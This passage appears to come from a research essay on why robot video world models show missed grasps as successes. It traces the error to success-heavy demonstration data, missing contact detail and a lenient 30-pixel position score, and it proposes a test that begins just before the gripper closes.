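*World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) offers another explanation. Demonstration recordings mostly show successful tasks, so a model learns that an object moves with the gripper whenever the gripper closes near it, even if the two don't touch.

Duan and colleagues prepared for this by including failures in the AgiBot training data, where about 20 percent of attempts failed or went badly. Suppose a model's input doesn't show whether the gripper will catch the fruit. The best estimate the model can learn from this data is an 80 percent chance of success. If it samples outcomes at that rate, it shows 80 percent of the real misses as successes, and if it always generates the likelier outcome, it shows every miss as a success. Its predictions are as good as its information allows, but they can't be used to identify which grasps will fail.

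On this account, the bias determines what the model shows when it lacks the information to distinguish a miss from a successful grasp. A balanced training set would make it show fewer misses as successes, but more successful grasps as misses. To get both right, the model needs precise information about how the fingers meet the fruit. The position score doesn't require that much precision, because it gives full marks for distance to anything within 30 pixels of its true place, and a gripper can miss the fruit by less than that.

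Some errors also turn a success into a failure. In one of the benchmark's examples, the robot closes all the drawers, but the generated video leaves the green drawer open, even though it follows the arm well. A model that had simply learned to finish every task would have closed it. The outcome score also combines successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often each model turns a miss into a catch.

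PokéWorld's training dealt with facts that had once been on the screen or followed from earlier play. Whether a grasp succeeds may depend on a gap of a few millimetres that the starting image never showed, and a model can't recover that gap by carrying a state through the whole recording. A test could separate this cause from drift and forgotten events by starting each model from a real image just before the gripper closes and scoring only the recordings where the real gripper missed. If a model still predicts that the gripper lifts the fruit, earlier drift or a forgotten event can't be the cause. If it predicts the miss from there but not from the start of the recording, the error arose in between.
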